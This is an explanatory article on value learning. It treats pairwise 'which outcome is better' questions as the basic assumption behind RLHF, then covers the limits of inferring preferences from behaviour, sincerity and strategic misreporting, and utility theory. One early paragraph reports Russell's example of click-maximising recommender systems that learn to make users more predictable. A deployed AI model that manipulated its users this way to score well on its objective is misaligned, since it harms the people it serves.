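# Asking people which outcome is better: pairwise comparisons as the simplest assumption in value learning

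## The proposal to ask people which outcome is better

In value learning, an artificial intelligence (AI) system infers what people want from evidence, instead of following goals that its designers wrote in advance. The evidence may be what people do, what they say, or how they react when something goes wrong. The designers must assume some relation between this evidence and what people want before the system can infer anything from it. The simplest assumption is that a person is an oracle, someone who knows which of two outcomes is better and answers truthfully when asked. If this were true, the system would only have to ask enough questions of the form "Is A better than B?" and use the answers to rank the outcomes.

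Much of the training behind chatbots depends on roughly this kind of answer. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the procedure, known as RLHF. Many paid workers compare pairs of texts, a program learns from their choices to score any text, and the language model is then trained to produce texts that score well. Writers on the subject more often take the underlying assumption for granted than argue for it, and they tend to state it one part at a time.

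### Why an AI system needs a source for what people want

Most AI systems pursue an objective that somebody supplied. A route planner minimises travel time, and a chess program tries to win. In *If We Succeed* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the standard model of AI. It suits puzzles and games, but Russell thinks people have very little chance of stating their objectives completely and correctly for a system that operates in the wider world. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives the example of programs that select what people see on social media, which typically maximise clicks. Russell argues that such a program will learn to make its users more predictable instead of simply showing them what they would like.

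Suppose a town owns an empty plot of land with four possible uses: a clinic, a park, housing and a car park. An AI system is planning on behalf of one resident, who ranks them in that order, from best to worst. A reasonable-sounding instruction, such as to get as many people as possible onto the plot each day, could easily produce the car park. Russell writes that our objectives "are in us, and not in the machines". The system might have every map, budget and traffic count in the town's files and still have no record of the resident's ranking.

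The system therefore has to learn what people value. The online forum LessWrong's *Value Learning* page credits this suggestion to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey, and Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* describes such systems as learning human values and then trying to act according to them. *What is ambitious value learning?* gives a reason to expect learning values to work better than writing them down: small errors in a hand-written specification can lead to bad results, whereas machine learning is good at using data to narrow down a vast range of possibilities.

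"Value" is a technical term here, roughly a synonym for utility, the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise". It need not involve morality. Russell explains this usage in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, in a passage that Gardels reprints in *Human-Compatible AI*.

### Outcomes, orderings and utility

An outcome is a way things could turn out, described fully enough that a person can judge it better or worse than another. "The clinic", for example, is shorthand for a building of a certain size, with staff at certain hours, a certain cost to taxpayers, and its effects on traffic and the neighbours. An outcome can also be a person's whole future life. Russell wants machines to predict "which life that person would prefer", and according to *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of his book, he imagines the person choosing between films of possible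 future lives, played from start to finish.

A preference ordering is a ranking of outcomes that covers every pair and contains no cycles. Decision theorists split this into two conditions, which *Utility Engineering* (2025) sets out. Completeness requires that for any two outcomes x and y, the person prefers x, prefers y, or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. A resident who ranked the clinic above the park, the park above housing, and housing above the clinic would violate transitivity, and the town could not name a best use among the three.

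A utility function assigns higher numbers to better outcomes, so U(x) > U(y) exactly when the person prefers x to y. The numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent the resident's ranking, and 100, 3, 2 and 1 represent it equally well. The gap of 97 between clinic and park has no meaning, because so far the numbers represent only the ranking. Economists call this ordinal utility. Cardinal utility also represents how large the differences are, which a ranking alone is not enough to establish.

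In computer science, an oracle is a usually imaginary device that answers one kind of question and whose answers an algorithm takes as given. A human oracle is a person in that role, whose answers the designers assume are correct. (Some writers on AI safety also use "oracle" to mean an AI system built to answer questions.) *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) gives a formal version, a "comparison oracle" that models human evaluators. It compares two trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what a system did. Its answers are based on a reward function, a numerical statement of goals that the learning system cannot observe directly.

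Designers score a learned model against a ground truth, which they do not check in turn. If the person who labelled a set of animal photographs called a fox a dog, a model that answers "dog" is scored as correct. Somebody could catch that mistake by looking at the animal again, but other questions have nothing comparable to check. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Nathan Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. He contrasts this with asking who the president of the United States is, where one answer is clearly right. According to *Value learning in the absence of ground truth*, current value learning in general assumes that human values have a ground truth. The paper looks for ways to do without one.

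### The proposal in three steps

With these terms the proposal is short:

1. People know what is good, at least well enough to tell which of two outcomes is better.
2. Somebody can ask them, one pair at a time, and they will answer.
3. The system infers a utility ordering from the answers.

Four uses for the plot make six pairs, so the resident answers six questions. The clinic wins all three of its comparisons, the park wins two, housing wins one and the car park wins none. Those totals are already a utility function, and they give the system a full ranking rather than just a favourite. If the town turns out to have no money for a clinic, the ranking shows that the park is the resident's next choice.

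*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) probably contains the closest published statement of the whole idea. It proposes asking people many questions about what they want, including whether an action or outcome is better or worse, training a model of their values on the answers, and optimising an AI system to do well according to that model. If people answered all such questions reliably and accurately, the only remaining uncertainties would be about machine learning. Much of the paper discusses how people fall short of this. *Normative assumptions* poses the same idea as a question, "why not ask… humans?", then doubts that their answers are a reliable guide to their values.

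Nobody could ask about every pair of outcomes that matters, since even a thousand outcomes make 499,500 pairs. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) addresses the practical case, where people have compared a negligible fraction of the possible pairs and the learned function has to generalise to the rest. This difficulty is serious, but it is separate from the proposal itself. *What is ambitious value learning?* treats defining the behaviour people would want from an AI system and computing that behaviour as separate problems, and it allows a definition to assume unlimited computing power or "arbitrarily many queries to a human". Read as a definition, the proposal sets the system's goal as whatever ordering the complete set of answers would give. Estimating that ordering from a few thousand answers is a statistical problem.

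### Five premises

The answers can serve as ground truth only if five things hold:

- Authority: what the person judges better is the standard the AI system should serve.
- Sincerity: the person says what they judge.
- Knowledge: the person understands both outcomes.
- Order: the answers cover every pair and contain no cycles.
- Stability: the answer does not depend on how or when somebody asks the question, or on who asks it.

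Each premise can fail while the others hold. A resident may understand both options but insincerely say "park" to please a neighbour. Another may sincerely pick the clinic without knowing that a bigger one nearby would close as a result. Authority differs from the other premises because it concerns what the system ought to do with the answers, not how the person arrives at them.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) sets out a thesis about the authority of preferences, that an AI system aligned to a single person should act to maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences. The researcher Sophie Bridgers defends the weaker claim that if no human would endorse an AI system's action even under the best conditions, the action is by definition not in line with human values. This makes endorsement necessary without making it sufficient, and Bridgers accepts that people can be wrong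 about their own values.

A comment under *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a scheme in which the system first learns how people want their lives to go. In the scheme's mistake model (its account of how people's behaviour departs from what would serve their goals), anything people do might be a mistake, except what they say about how they want their lives to go. This exception assumes that people know what they want and report it sincerely. The proposal to ask for comparisons makes a similar exception for answers about which outcome is better.

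Order is the assumption of completeness and transitivity again, applied to what a person will say. Some changes of answer don't violate stability. *Normative assumptions* describes someone who prefers cereal to curry most mornings and curry to cereal at lunch. People wouldn't call this irrational. Cereal at breakfast and cereal at lunch are different outcomes, and a full enough description would distinguish them. A change of answer counts against stability when neither outcome has changed and only something irrelevant has, such as the order in which the questioner mentions them.

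All five premises concern one person. A real town has thousands of residents who disagree, and combining their orderings is a further problem. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* also focuses mostly on a single individual, because the problem "is already hard for a single person".

### Where the idea comes from

Psychologists used comparisons to measure people's judgments long before anyone trained a computer on them. The *Conclusion* of a Stanford textbook on machine learning from human preferences traces the method to Thurstone's law of comparative judgment (1927), which came from research on how people perceive physical stimuli, and then to the Bradley–Terry model (1952), in which the chance of choosing one option over another rises with the difference between their utilities. Economics contributed the link between preference and utility. As Russell recounts, Daniel Bernoulli defined value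 by an internal quantity, which he called utility, instead of an external one, typically money, and in 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions, including transitivity, can be viewed as maximising expected utility. Lambert and colleagues trace the current practice in machine learning to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017 on simulated control problems. Researchers first applied it to language models in 2019 by having people choose among four texts at a time, and later work on summaries used two. Lambert and colleagues also list assumptions that the practice inherited, the most basic being that human preferences exist and that all of them can be measured.

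### Other ways of finding out what people want

The town could ask the resident "What should we build?", but the answer would mix a judgement about what is good with beliefs about how to get it. A resident who ranks a working clinic highest may still reply "a park" because they believe no doctor would come to work in the town. A comparison between outcomes takes the working clinic as given and leaves the system to find out whether doctors would come. This matters when the system knows more than the person about how to achieve an outcome, since a system that imitates people's decisions can at best match their performance. In practice, the distinction between outcomes and actions is less clear, because the workers who train chatbots compare replies, which are actions by the system.

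The town could also ask for scores. *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities* (2021) distinguishes between asking an expert for the utility of a decision in a given situation and asking only which of two utilities is larger. Scoring each use of the plot out of 100 would show how much better a person thinks one use is than another, which a comparison leaves out, but one person's 70 may be another's 90. Comparisons can also be hard to make. The same paper considers asking people to compare the total utility of two whole decision rules, and notes that even for a small task of sorting a million images, a person would have to weigh a million predictions at once.

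The remaining alternative is to watch what people do without asking them anything. *A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment* (2018) describes both methods: a system can infer a person's preferences from a finite sample of binary choices between options, or it can use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain what people do. Russell treats human behaviour, including requests and commands, as the ultimate source of information about human preferences, so an answer to a question also counts as behaviour. The two methods differ in what the designers assume about that behaviour. Someone who sees the resident looking for a parking space every morning could conclude that the town needs a car park, but the resident may drive only because there is no bus. Behaviour alone does not show which explanation is right, so a designer must add extra assumptions, which *The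 dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) likens to the labels on training data. In the proposal, the label is the resident's own statement that the clinic would be better than the car park.

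## Why watching behaviour is not enough

Even if the town recorded the resident's every vote, walk past the empty plot and search for a parking space for years, it could not work out what the resident wants, because the same records fit many combinations of goals and mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows this. A system that learns from behaviour therefore also needs an assumption about how well people act on their goals.

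The AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a version of the task with unlimited data and computing power. The system has a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must use it to find some reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem and considers it wide open.

### Three readings of the same votes

Mindermann and Armstrong model a person as two parts, a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, a complete rule for what the person does in every situation, so it includes all of the person's good sense, biases and blind spots. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π when p(R) = π. The paper assumes that the system already has a perfect description of π, so further watching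 would add no information, and the system would still have to infer both p and R from that single equation.

Suppose the town holds six ballots, one for each pair of uses, and the resident always votes for whichever use comes earlier in the order clinic, park, housing, car park. At least three pairs fit these votes:

| Planner | Reward for clinic, park, housing, car park | How the planner chooses | Best use, according to the reward |
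|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 4, 3, 2, 1 | Takes the higher reward | Clinic |
| Anti-rational | −4, −3, −2, −1 | Takes the lower reward | Car park |
| Indifferent | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Casts these votes whatever the reward | None |

In the ballot between clinic and car park, the anti-rational resident has rewards of −4 and −1, chooses the lower one, and votes for the clinic. Choosing the lower of the negated rewards gives the same vote as choosing the higher of the original ones. Every reading in the table predicts the same six votes, but a system that accepted the anti-rational reading would build a car park for a resident who had voted against it every time.

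The problem extends beyond these three pairs. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward and output the policy. Mindermann and Armstrong then ask how badly a system could do if it acted without knowing the reward. They measure this by regret, the gap between the value of the best policy and the value of the system's policy. A theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) implies that, whatever the system does, some reward function remains for which its regret is at least half the worst possible. The paper compares the difficulty to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

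Economists and computer scientists already knew of milder ambiguities, which arise even when the person makes no mistakes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that an expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to a term that depends on the state. Roughly, adding a bonus for arriving in a state and removing it on leaving doesn't change the best course of action. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a still simpler method, which scores each action by the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. These scores fit the behaviour perfectly but differ from the true rewards, and they can give wrong predictions when the environment changes. Experiments that move people between environments may therefore help, but not with the anti-rational resident, whose votes match the rational resident's in every environment.

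### Why simplicity does not pick out the sensible reading

The anti-rational resident is an absurd hypothesis. Scientists usually deal with absurd hypotheses that fit the data by preferring simpler ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. This length depends on the programming language, so they restrict the argument to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as negating a function or finding the largest of several numbers need only short programs. The argument has five steps:

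1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can recover the policy by applying the planner to the reward. The shortest program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
2. Anyone who has the policy can build certain pairs from it with a few extra instructions. The indifferent planner is the policy plus an instruction to ignore the reward. Another such pair combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that pays 1 for whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else.
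3. These degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be, and a preference for simplicity does not exclude them.
4. Two minus signs turn any pair (p, R) into (−p, −R). The sensible pair and its exact opposite are therefore almost equally complex.
5. The sensible pair, meaning one that agrees with people's own judgements about what is rational, is probably more complex than the degenerate pairs.

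The fifth step depends on how much a sensible account of a person has to include. In experiments on anchoring, an irrelevant number such as the last digits of a social security number changed how much people would pay for goods. A sensible pair would have to specify how large this effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and who is most prone to it. The indifferent planner needs none of this, because it treats nothing as a bias. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* similarly argues that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's whole policy, so some of that information has to come from elsewhere. People also disagree about what is rational. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, in which participants disagreed about which choice was rational and some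 changed their minds after hearing an argument.

This step is a conjecture, as the paper acknowledges, and it is weaker than the rest. A sensible pair could contain more information than the policy and still be the shortest way to generate it. The laws of physics, for example, describe a great many events compactly while also determining what would have happened under other conditions. Centuries of failure to find a simple theory of human rationality show that such a theory is hard to find, not that it would be long. The fourth step does not depend on this conjecture, because even if the sensible pair were the shortest, its opposite would be only slightly longer.

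Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the degenerate pairs, at least if planners can read the code of a reward function. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude these pairs, but it would probably admit others that divide the complexity more evenly.

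A few common-sense constraints are not enough to rule out the wrong readings of behaviour. A reader commenting on Stuart Armstrong's plain-language account of the result describes picking up a kitchen knife and making a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves. The reader thinks this one example is enough to discard the anti-rational reading. Armstrong replies that any particular reading is easy to reject, but that a great many others remain, often simpler than the sensible one, and that adding enough examples to exclude them all would amount to writing the sensible reading by hand. The reader's example also depends on already knowing that people don't want to stab themselves. That is an excellent assumption, but it can't be learned from watching someone make a sandwich.

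The system could also look at how the person makes decisions. The 2017 version of the paper describes a poker hand in which Alice has a full house, Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. Alice may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand, or may want to flatter Bob by losing and have inferred from Bob's confidence that Bob will win. Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure might be able to tell which reasoning led to the call. They would first have to know which part of the procedure represents the cards and which represents Bob's confidence. A brain has no labels to show this, and even the labels a programmer gives to variables in a program may mislead.

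### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

*Normative assumptions* defines a normative assumption as one that distinguishes between (p, R) and (p′, R′) when p(R) = p′(R′). Both pairs predict exactly the same behaviour, so ordinary learning never changes their relative probability. If the system starts with even odds between the rational and the anti-rational resident, the odds are still even after a thousand ballots. To change them, the designer can either change the prior, for example by starting at a thousand to one in favour of the rational resident, or add an extra update, so that an observation, such as an expression of regret, shifts the odds further than the evidence alone would justify. The two methods are equivalent, but sometimes only one is practical to compute.

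Research on learning from behaviour routinely relies on such assumptions. A common one is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value, so people usually choose well and make small mistakes more often than large ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning how to act and derives general guarantees about recovering their rewards under this assumption. It also notes that a perfect Boltzmann agent would have to estimate the value of every action exactly, which people can't do. Economists sometimes fix the reward instead. One example in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a serving player a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise, which makes the player's beliefs easier to infer.

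Under the oracle assumption, a resident who is asked which of two outcomes x and y is better says x exactly when R(x) > R(y). The assumption fixes the planner only for these answers and leaves it open for everything else the resident does. After six questions, the only compatible reward functions are those that give the resident's ranking. This rules out the reversed reward, under which the resident would have said that the car park was better than the clinic, and the zero reward, under which the resident would have said that neither was better.

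Once the ranking is fixed, the system can recognise mistakes in the resident's other behaviour. Suppose the resident votes in a seventh ballot and chooses the car park over the park. From the votes alone, the system couldn't tell whether the resident had changed their mind, misread the ballot paper or believed that the park would flood. If the resident still says that a park would be better than a car park, the system can treat the vote as a mistake and look for its cause. If the cause is a habit of choosing whatever the ballot paper lists first, the system could correct for it in other votes, including votes on matters it never asked about. The ranking doesn't show how serious the mistake is, since that depends on how much better the park would be.

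Questions can also cover outcomes that a person's behaviour has never involved. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of its author, who values not having a scorpion in the bedroom but has never had a chance to show this by running away from one. A system that only watched would have to predict this preference from other evidence instead of asking one question about it.

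None of this removes the need to model people's mistakes. In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Rohin Shah observes that schemes for learning a utility function can typically be restated as assumptions about the mistake model. In those terms, the oracle proposal assumes that a person's answers are free of error but that their other behaviour may not be. If an answer is mistaken, the system will take it as the person's real goal and then classify sensible behaviour that conflicts with it as a mistake.

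Designers can relax the exemption. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) uses a language model to estimate how likely each answer is to reflect a cognitive bias, and treats answers as less rational the more likely they are to be biased. Designers must then trust the language model's estimates instead of trusting every answer, and the paper acknowledges the risk of paternalism when a model overrules what people explicitly said.

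According to Christiano, any system meant to do better than people needs a mistake model. Machine learning usually aims for accuracy, but a perfectly accurate model of the resident would reproduce the resident's bad votes along with the good ones. To improve on those votes, the system has to identify which parts of the resident's behaviour to discard. Christiano doubts that writing down a model of human imperfections would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour, and sees no way to learn a mistake model by standard methods, because accuracy doesn't separate the good part of a decision from the bad part. Simple error models are good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city. The oracle assumption is attractive because designers need only one kind of answer they can trust instead of a catalogue of human biases.

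### Whether people say what they judge

Answers are behaviour too, and people can have reasons for giving them that have nothing to do with which outcome is better. The sincerity premise rules such reasons out. *Normative assumptions* has an example that shows how much depends on this. A person has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and then says either "I'm happy with my gift" or "I'm unhappy with my gift". This person says "happy" after receiving the sword and "unhappy" after receiving the phone. Four numbers, any of which can be negative, describe what the person wants:

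- α is how much more the person values having the sword than having the phone.
- β is how much the person values saying "happy" instead of "unhappy", whatever the gift.
- γ is the extra value of saying "happy" after receiving the sword.
- δ is the extra value of saying "happy" after receiving the phone.

A rational person says "happy" after the sword only if β + γ is at least zero, and "unhappy" after the phone only if β + δ is at most zero, so γ ≥ −β ≥ δ. For an anti-rational person both inequalities reverse, giving γ ≤ −β ≤ δ. Neither condition includes α, because the gift arrives by chance and the person's words can't change it. Treated purely as behaviour, those words are therefore no evidence of which gift the person prefers. For instance, someone with α = −1, β = 0, γ = 1 and δ = −1 would rather have the phone but likes to pretend otherwise, and does so competently, and this liar fits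 the data as well as an honest person who loves the sword.

The normative assumption that expressions of regret are accurate requires α ≥ 0, which is all the system needs to know to choose a present. The person may still be anti-rational. With α = 1, β = 0, γ = −1 and δ = 1, for example, they want the sword, want to hide this, and fail to hide it every time. Once the assumption has connected words to goals, simplicity can help determine whether the person is rational, provided the system observes more kinds of behaviour. If the person can influence which gift arrives, tries to get the sword and then claims to be happy with it, the simplest explanation is that they are rational. The alternative is a planner that is rational about obtaining swords and anti-rational about discussing them, which takes a longer program.

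The resident's answers are sincere when they depend only on the value of the outcomes, the counterpart of α. A resident who says "park" to please a neighbour is responding instead to the value of saying it. How likely this is depends on the setting. *Normative assumptions* gives the example of someone speaking to a beloved but formal relative who has just given them the present.

One remedy is to train the system on examples of lies, but *Normative assumptions* points out that a database of labelled lies about values is itself a collection of human answers, with the same weaknesses. *Using lying to detect human values* proposes training on lies about facts instead, then applying the detector to statements about values. This needs a further normative assumption, that people lie about their values in much the same way as they lie about facts. People are poor at detecting lies. According to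 *In their own words*, an analysis of 206 studies found that the 24,483 participants judged 54% of statements correctly, recognising 47% of lies and 61% of truths. They had no training or aids, so a machine might do better. The same article reports that most people tell the truth most of the time, which is more encouraging for the sincerity premise. A comment under *Using lying to detect human values* raises the harder case of people who sincerely believe that they love animals and don't notice that they behave otherwise. A lie detector would pass their statements, because they are mistaken about themselves rather than lying.

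People have more reason to lie when their answers compete with other people's. Suppose the town asks three residents and adds up how many comparisons each use wins, a method called the Borda count. The first is the resident from the running example. The other two rank the uses the same way, except that they prefer the park to the clinic. If everyone is honest, the park wins eight comparisons and the clinic seven. If the first resident pretends to like the park least, the park drops to six and the clinic wins with seven. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes how training on human comparisons can apply the Borda count implicitly, which gives people who understand the rule an incentive to misreport.

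Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that a single strategic participant can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the participant disagrees strongly with everyone else and exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody, including the participant, cares about. They also prove that if a method makes honesty everyone's best strategy in every case, then with k participants it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare in the worst case. The proof uses a theorem from voting theory, by which such a method must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options. Under extra assumptions, they can do better with a cautious estimate based on the median of the participants' preferences, which reduces the gain from lying as the data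 grow. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) notes that several recent studies of models trained repeatedly on new feedback assume that workers always report their real preferences.

For one person the bound is 1/1, so that person loses nothing by answering honestly. If the system works only for the resident and builds whatever the resident ranks first, a false ranking can only make the resident worse off. The assumption that people answer sincerely is therefore much easier to defend for a single person than for a town, although people may still give false answers out of politeness or embarrassment.

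### How people read one another's goals

People constantly infer each other's preferences from behaviour, and often confirm that others have read them correctly. Armstrong's *Is my result wrong* reconciles this with the impossibility result by suggesting that evolution gave people similar mental machinery for interpreting one another. Two neighbours who watch the resident will therefore reach similar conclusions about what the resident wants, and the resident, using the same machinery on their own thoughts, will roughly agree. On this account, people can get from behaviour to preferences because they share assumptions that the behaviour itself does not contain.

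*Humans interpreting humans* turns this into an explicit normative assumption that one human's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about them. Anyone who sees a person turn red, shout and throw a punch will conclude that the person is probably angry. Shah suggests that people may be born with a strong expectation that others pursue what they want. In the discussion under *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, a reader imagines two business owners, one who seeks profit and one who seeks losses but perversely fails to make them, and doubts that anyone could tell them apart. Shah sensibly replies that the description of the second owner would be wrong, but his reply relies on the expectation that people pursue what they want, since the owners' behaviour does not support it.

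Shared assumptions have limits even among people who know each other well. When patients can't make medical decisions, doctors often ask a relative or another surrogate what the patient would have wanted. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 studies that put 151 hypothetical scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, most of them about treatment needed to keep the patient alive. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that the surrogates predicted the patients' choices correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than those assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no significant difference. To judge whether a prediction was correct, the researchers compared it with the patient's own answer.

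Armstrong expects these shared abilities to work well only in typical situations, and to vary somewhat between people and cultures. *Is my result wrong* gives the example of programmers who build a clickbait detector by collecting headlines that people click on but, in the programmers' judgement, don't really want to read. The detector may work for users who resemble the programmers, but Armstrong expects it to do poorly in unfamiliar situations, and a powerful AI could create many of those.

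Asking the resident relies on the same kind of assumption, but the resident has better evidence than any observer because they know why they drive, which a neighbour has to guess.

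## From consistent answers to a utility function

Suppose all five premises hold and the town can ask the resident as many questions as it likes. The resident's answers then rank the four uses, and a utility function can always represent that ranking. If the resident also compares gambles, the answers show how far apart the uses are in utility.

### Why a consistent ranking always has a utility function

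The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states the basic theorem that, for any finite set of outcomes, a utility function can represent a person's preferences if and only if they are complete and transitive. Both conditions apply to the relation "at least as good as", which allows for ties.

To prove it, give each outcome a score equal to the number of other outcomes it beats.

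1. If x is better than y, then by transitivity x beats everything that y beats. It also beats y itself, so its score is higher by at least one.
2. If x and y are equally good, then by transitivity they beat exactly the same outcomes, so their scores are equal.
3. If x has the higher score, then by completeness either x is better, y is better, or they are equally good. Step 1 rules out y being better, and step 2 rules out a tie, so x is better.

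The score is therefore higher exactly when the outcome is better, which makes it a utility function. Conversely, any preferences that match a set of numbers must be complete and transitive, because "at least as large as" is complete and transitive for numbers.

A person who answers "no" to "Is A better than B?" may think that B is better or that the two are equally good. Asking the question both ways settles this, since two "no" answers mean a tie. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) gives a version of the theorem for such answers, with two conditions. The person never says both that A is better than B and that B is better than A. And if they say that A is not better than B, and that B is not better than C, they also say that A is not better than C. When two "no" answers count as a tie, these conditions are equivalent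 to completeness and transitivity.

The resident's scores are 3 for the clinic, 2 for the park, 1 for housing and 0 for the car park. Applying any increasing function g to these scores gives the same ranking, because u(x) > u(y) exactly when g(u(x)) > g(u(y)). Cubing the scores, for example, gives 27, 8, 1 and 0.

The proof relies on counting outcomes, so it doesn't extend to infinite sets, which need further conditions. For example, a resident might want the largest possible clinic and care about the size of the park only when two designs have equally large clinics. If the sizes can take any value, this ranking is complete and transitive, but no utility function can represent it. For each clinic size, the utilities of a small park and a large park would mark the ends of an interval, and the intervals for different clinic sizes could not overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different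 fraction, but there are more possible clinic sizes than fractions. A town that measures to the nearest square metre avoids this problem because its list of designs is finite.

### Six questions or five

Four uses make six pairs, but the town can manage with five questions if it chooses each one in the light of earlier answers. One way is to sort the uses in pairs and then merge the pairs. Suppose it happens to pair the clinic with housing, and the park with the car park:

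1. Clinic or housing? Clinic.
2. Park or car park? Park.
3. Clinic or park? Clinic, which is therefore the best of the four.
4. Housing or park? Park, which comes second.
5. Housing or car park? Housing, which leaves the car park last.

The clinic beats housing and housing beats the car park, so the town infers by transitivity that the clinic beats the car park and never asks about that pair. With luckier pairs, four questions would have been enough, but no procedure can guarantee that, because four uses have 24 possible orders and four answers with two possibilities each can distinguish only 16.

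The town can ask fewer questions only by assuming that the resident is consistent. If it asks about all six pairs, it can check whether the answers form an ordering. With this sorting procedure, the town asks only questions whose answers it can't already infer, so the answers can't contradict one another, even if some are wrong.

### Why a ranking cannot guide choice under risk

Towns rarely choose between guaranteed outcomes. Suppose this town can either build a park now or apply for a clinic grant with an even chance of success. If the application fails, the plot will become a car park. The usual way to compare such plans is by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Two sets of utilities that rank the outcomes in the same order can favour different plans.

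| Utilities of clinic, park, housing, car park | Certain park | Even gamble between clinic and car park | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 | Park |
| 10, 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | Gamble |

More questions about the four certain uses wouldn't help, since the resident has already ranked them completely. The ranking settles some risky choices. For example, a 60% chance of the clinic, with the car park otherwise, is better than a 50% chance, however much the resident prefers the clinic. But the ranking can't settle a choice where one plan has a higher chance of the best outcome and also a higher chance of the worst.

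The same difficulty affects the evaluation of AI systems. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) treat a program that writes text as a gamble whose possible outcomes are all the texts it might produce. Counting how often people prefer one program's texts to another's gives a slight improvement the same weight as a disaster. So people may prefer program X's texts to program Y's in more than half of all comparisons and still have good reason to prefer Y, if X occasionally fails catastrophically.

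Researchers often ask people to score each text from 1 to 5 and then average the scores. Averaging treats the steps between scores as equal, but the people giving the scores may not intend that. According to a survey that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite, 31 of 38 papers using such scales interpreted them this way, and only one justified it. Even if the steps are equal, rounding can reverse a preference. Suppose a reader values texts on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and rounds up to the next whole number. Every text from program X is worth 2.1, so the reader scores it as 3. Program Y's texts are worth 2 half the time and 3 the other half, and rounding leaves those values unchanged. Y's texts are worth more on average (2.5 against 2.1), but X's get the higher average score (3 against 2.5).

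Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had people read some of each program's stories and then estimate how likely they were to prefer one program to the other. The study used several sizes of the language model GPT-3, along with stories by human writers. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect five results. The whole-program comparisons recovered all five, whereas average scores on a five-point scale recovered two. The average scores also put the human writers significantly below the largest model, which the researchers thought was probably wrong. People can therefore give useful answers about gambles, at least when they have seen samples of what each gamble produces.

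### Measuring utility with gambles

The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 that a person's choices between gambles could show how far apart outcomes are in value, and von Neumann and Morgenstern later built a full theory on the idea. A gamble is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome is a gamble that gives that outcome with probability 1. The theory has four conditions, or axioms. Completeness and transitivity now apply to gambles as well as to certain outcomes, and the other two are new:
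- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then for some probability p the person is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
- Independence: for every C and every probability p above zero, A is at least as good as B exactly when a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as one that gives B with probability p and C otherwise.

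Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them, however small, would be acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who think they would never risk their lives for $10 would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 note, despite the tiny risk of being killed by a car. Independence means that the person can ignore whatever two gambles have in common. If the resident prefers the clinic to the park, they should also prefer a ticket with some chance of winning the clinic to one with the same chance of winning the park, provided both tickets give the same result when they lose.

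According to the theorem, a person's preferences over gambles satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The theorem also assumes that the person treats a gamble whose prizes are further gambles as equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall probabilities.

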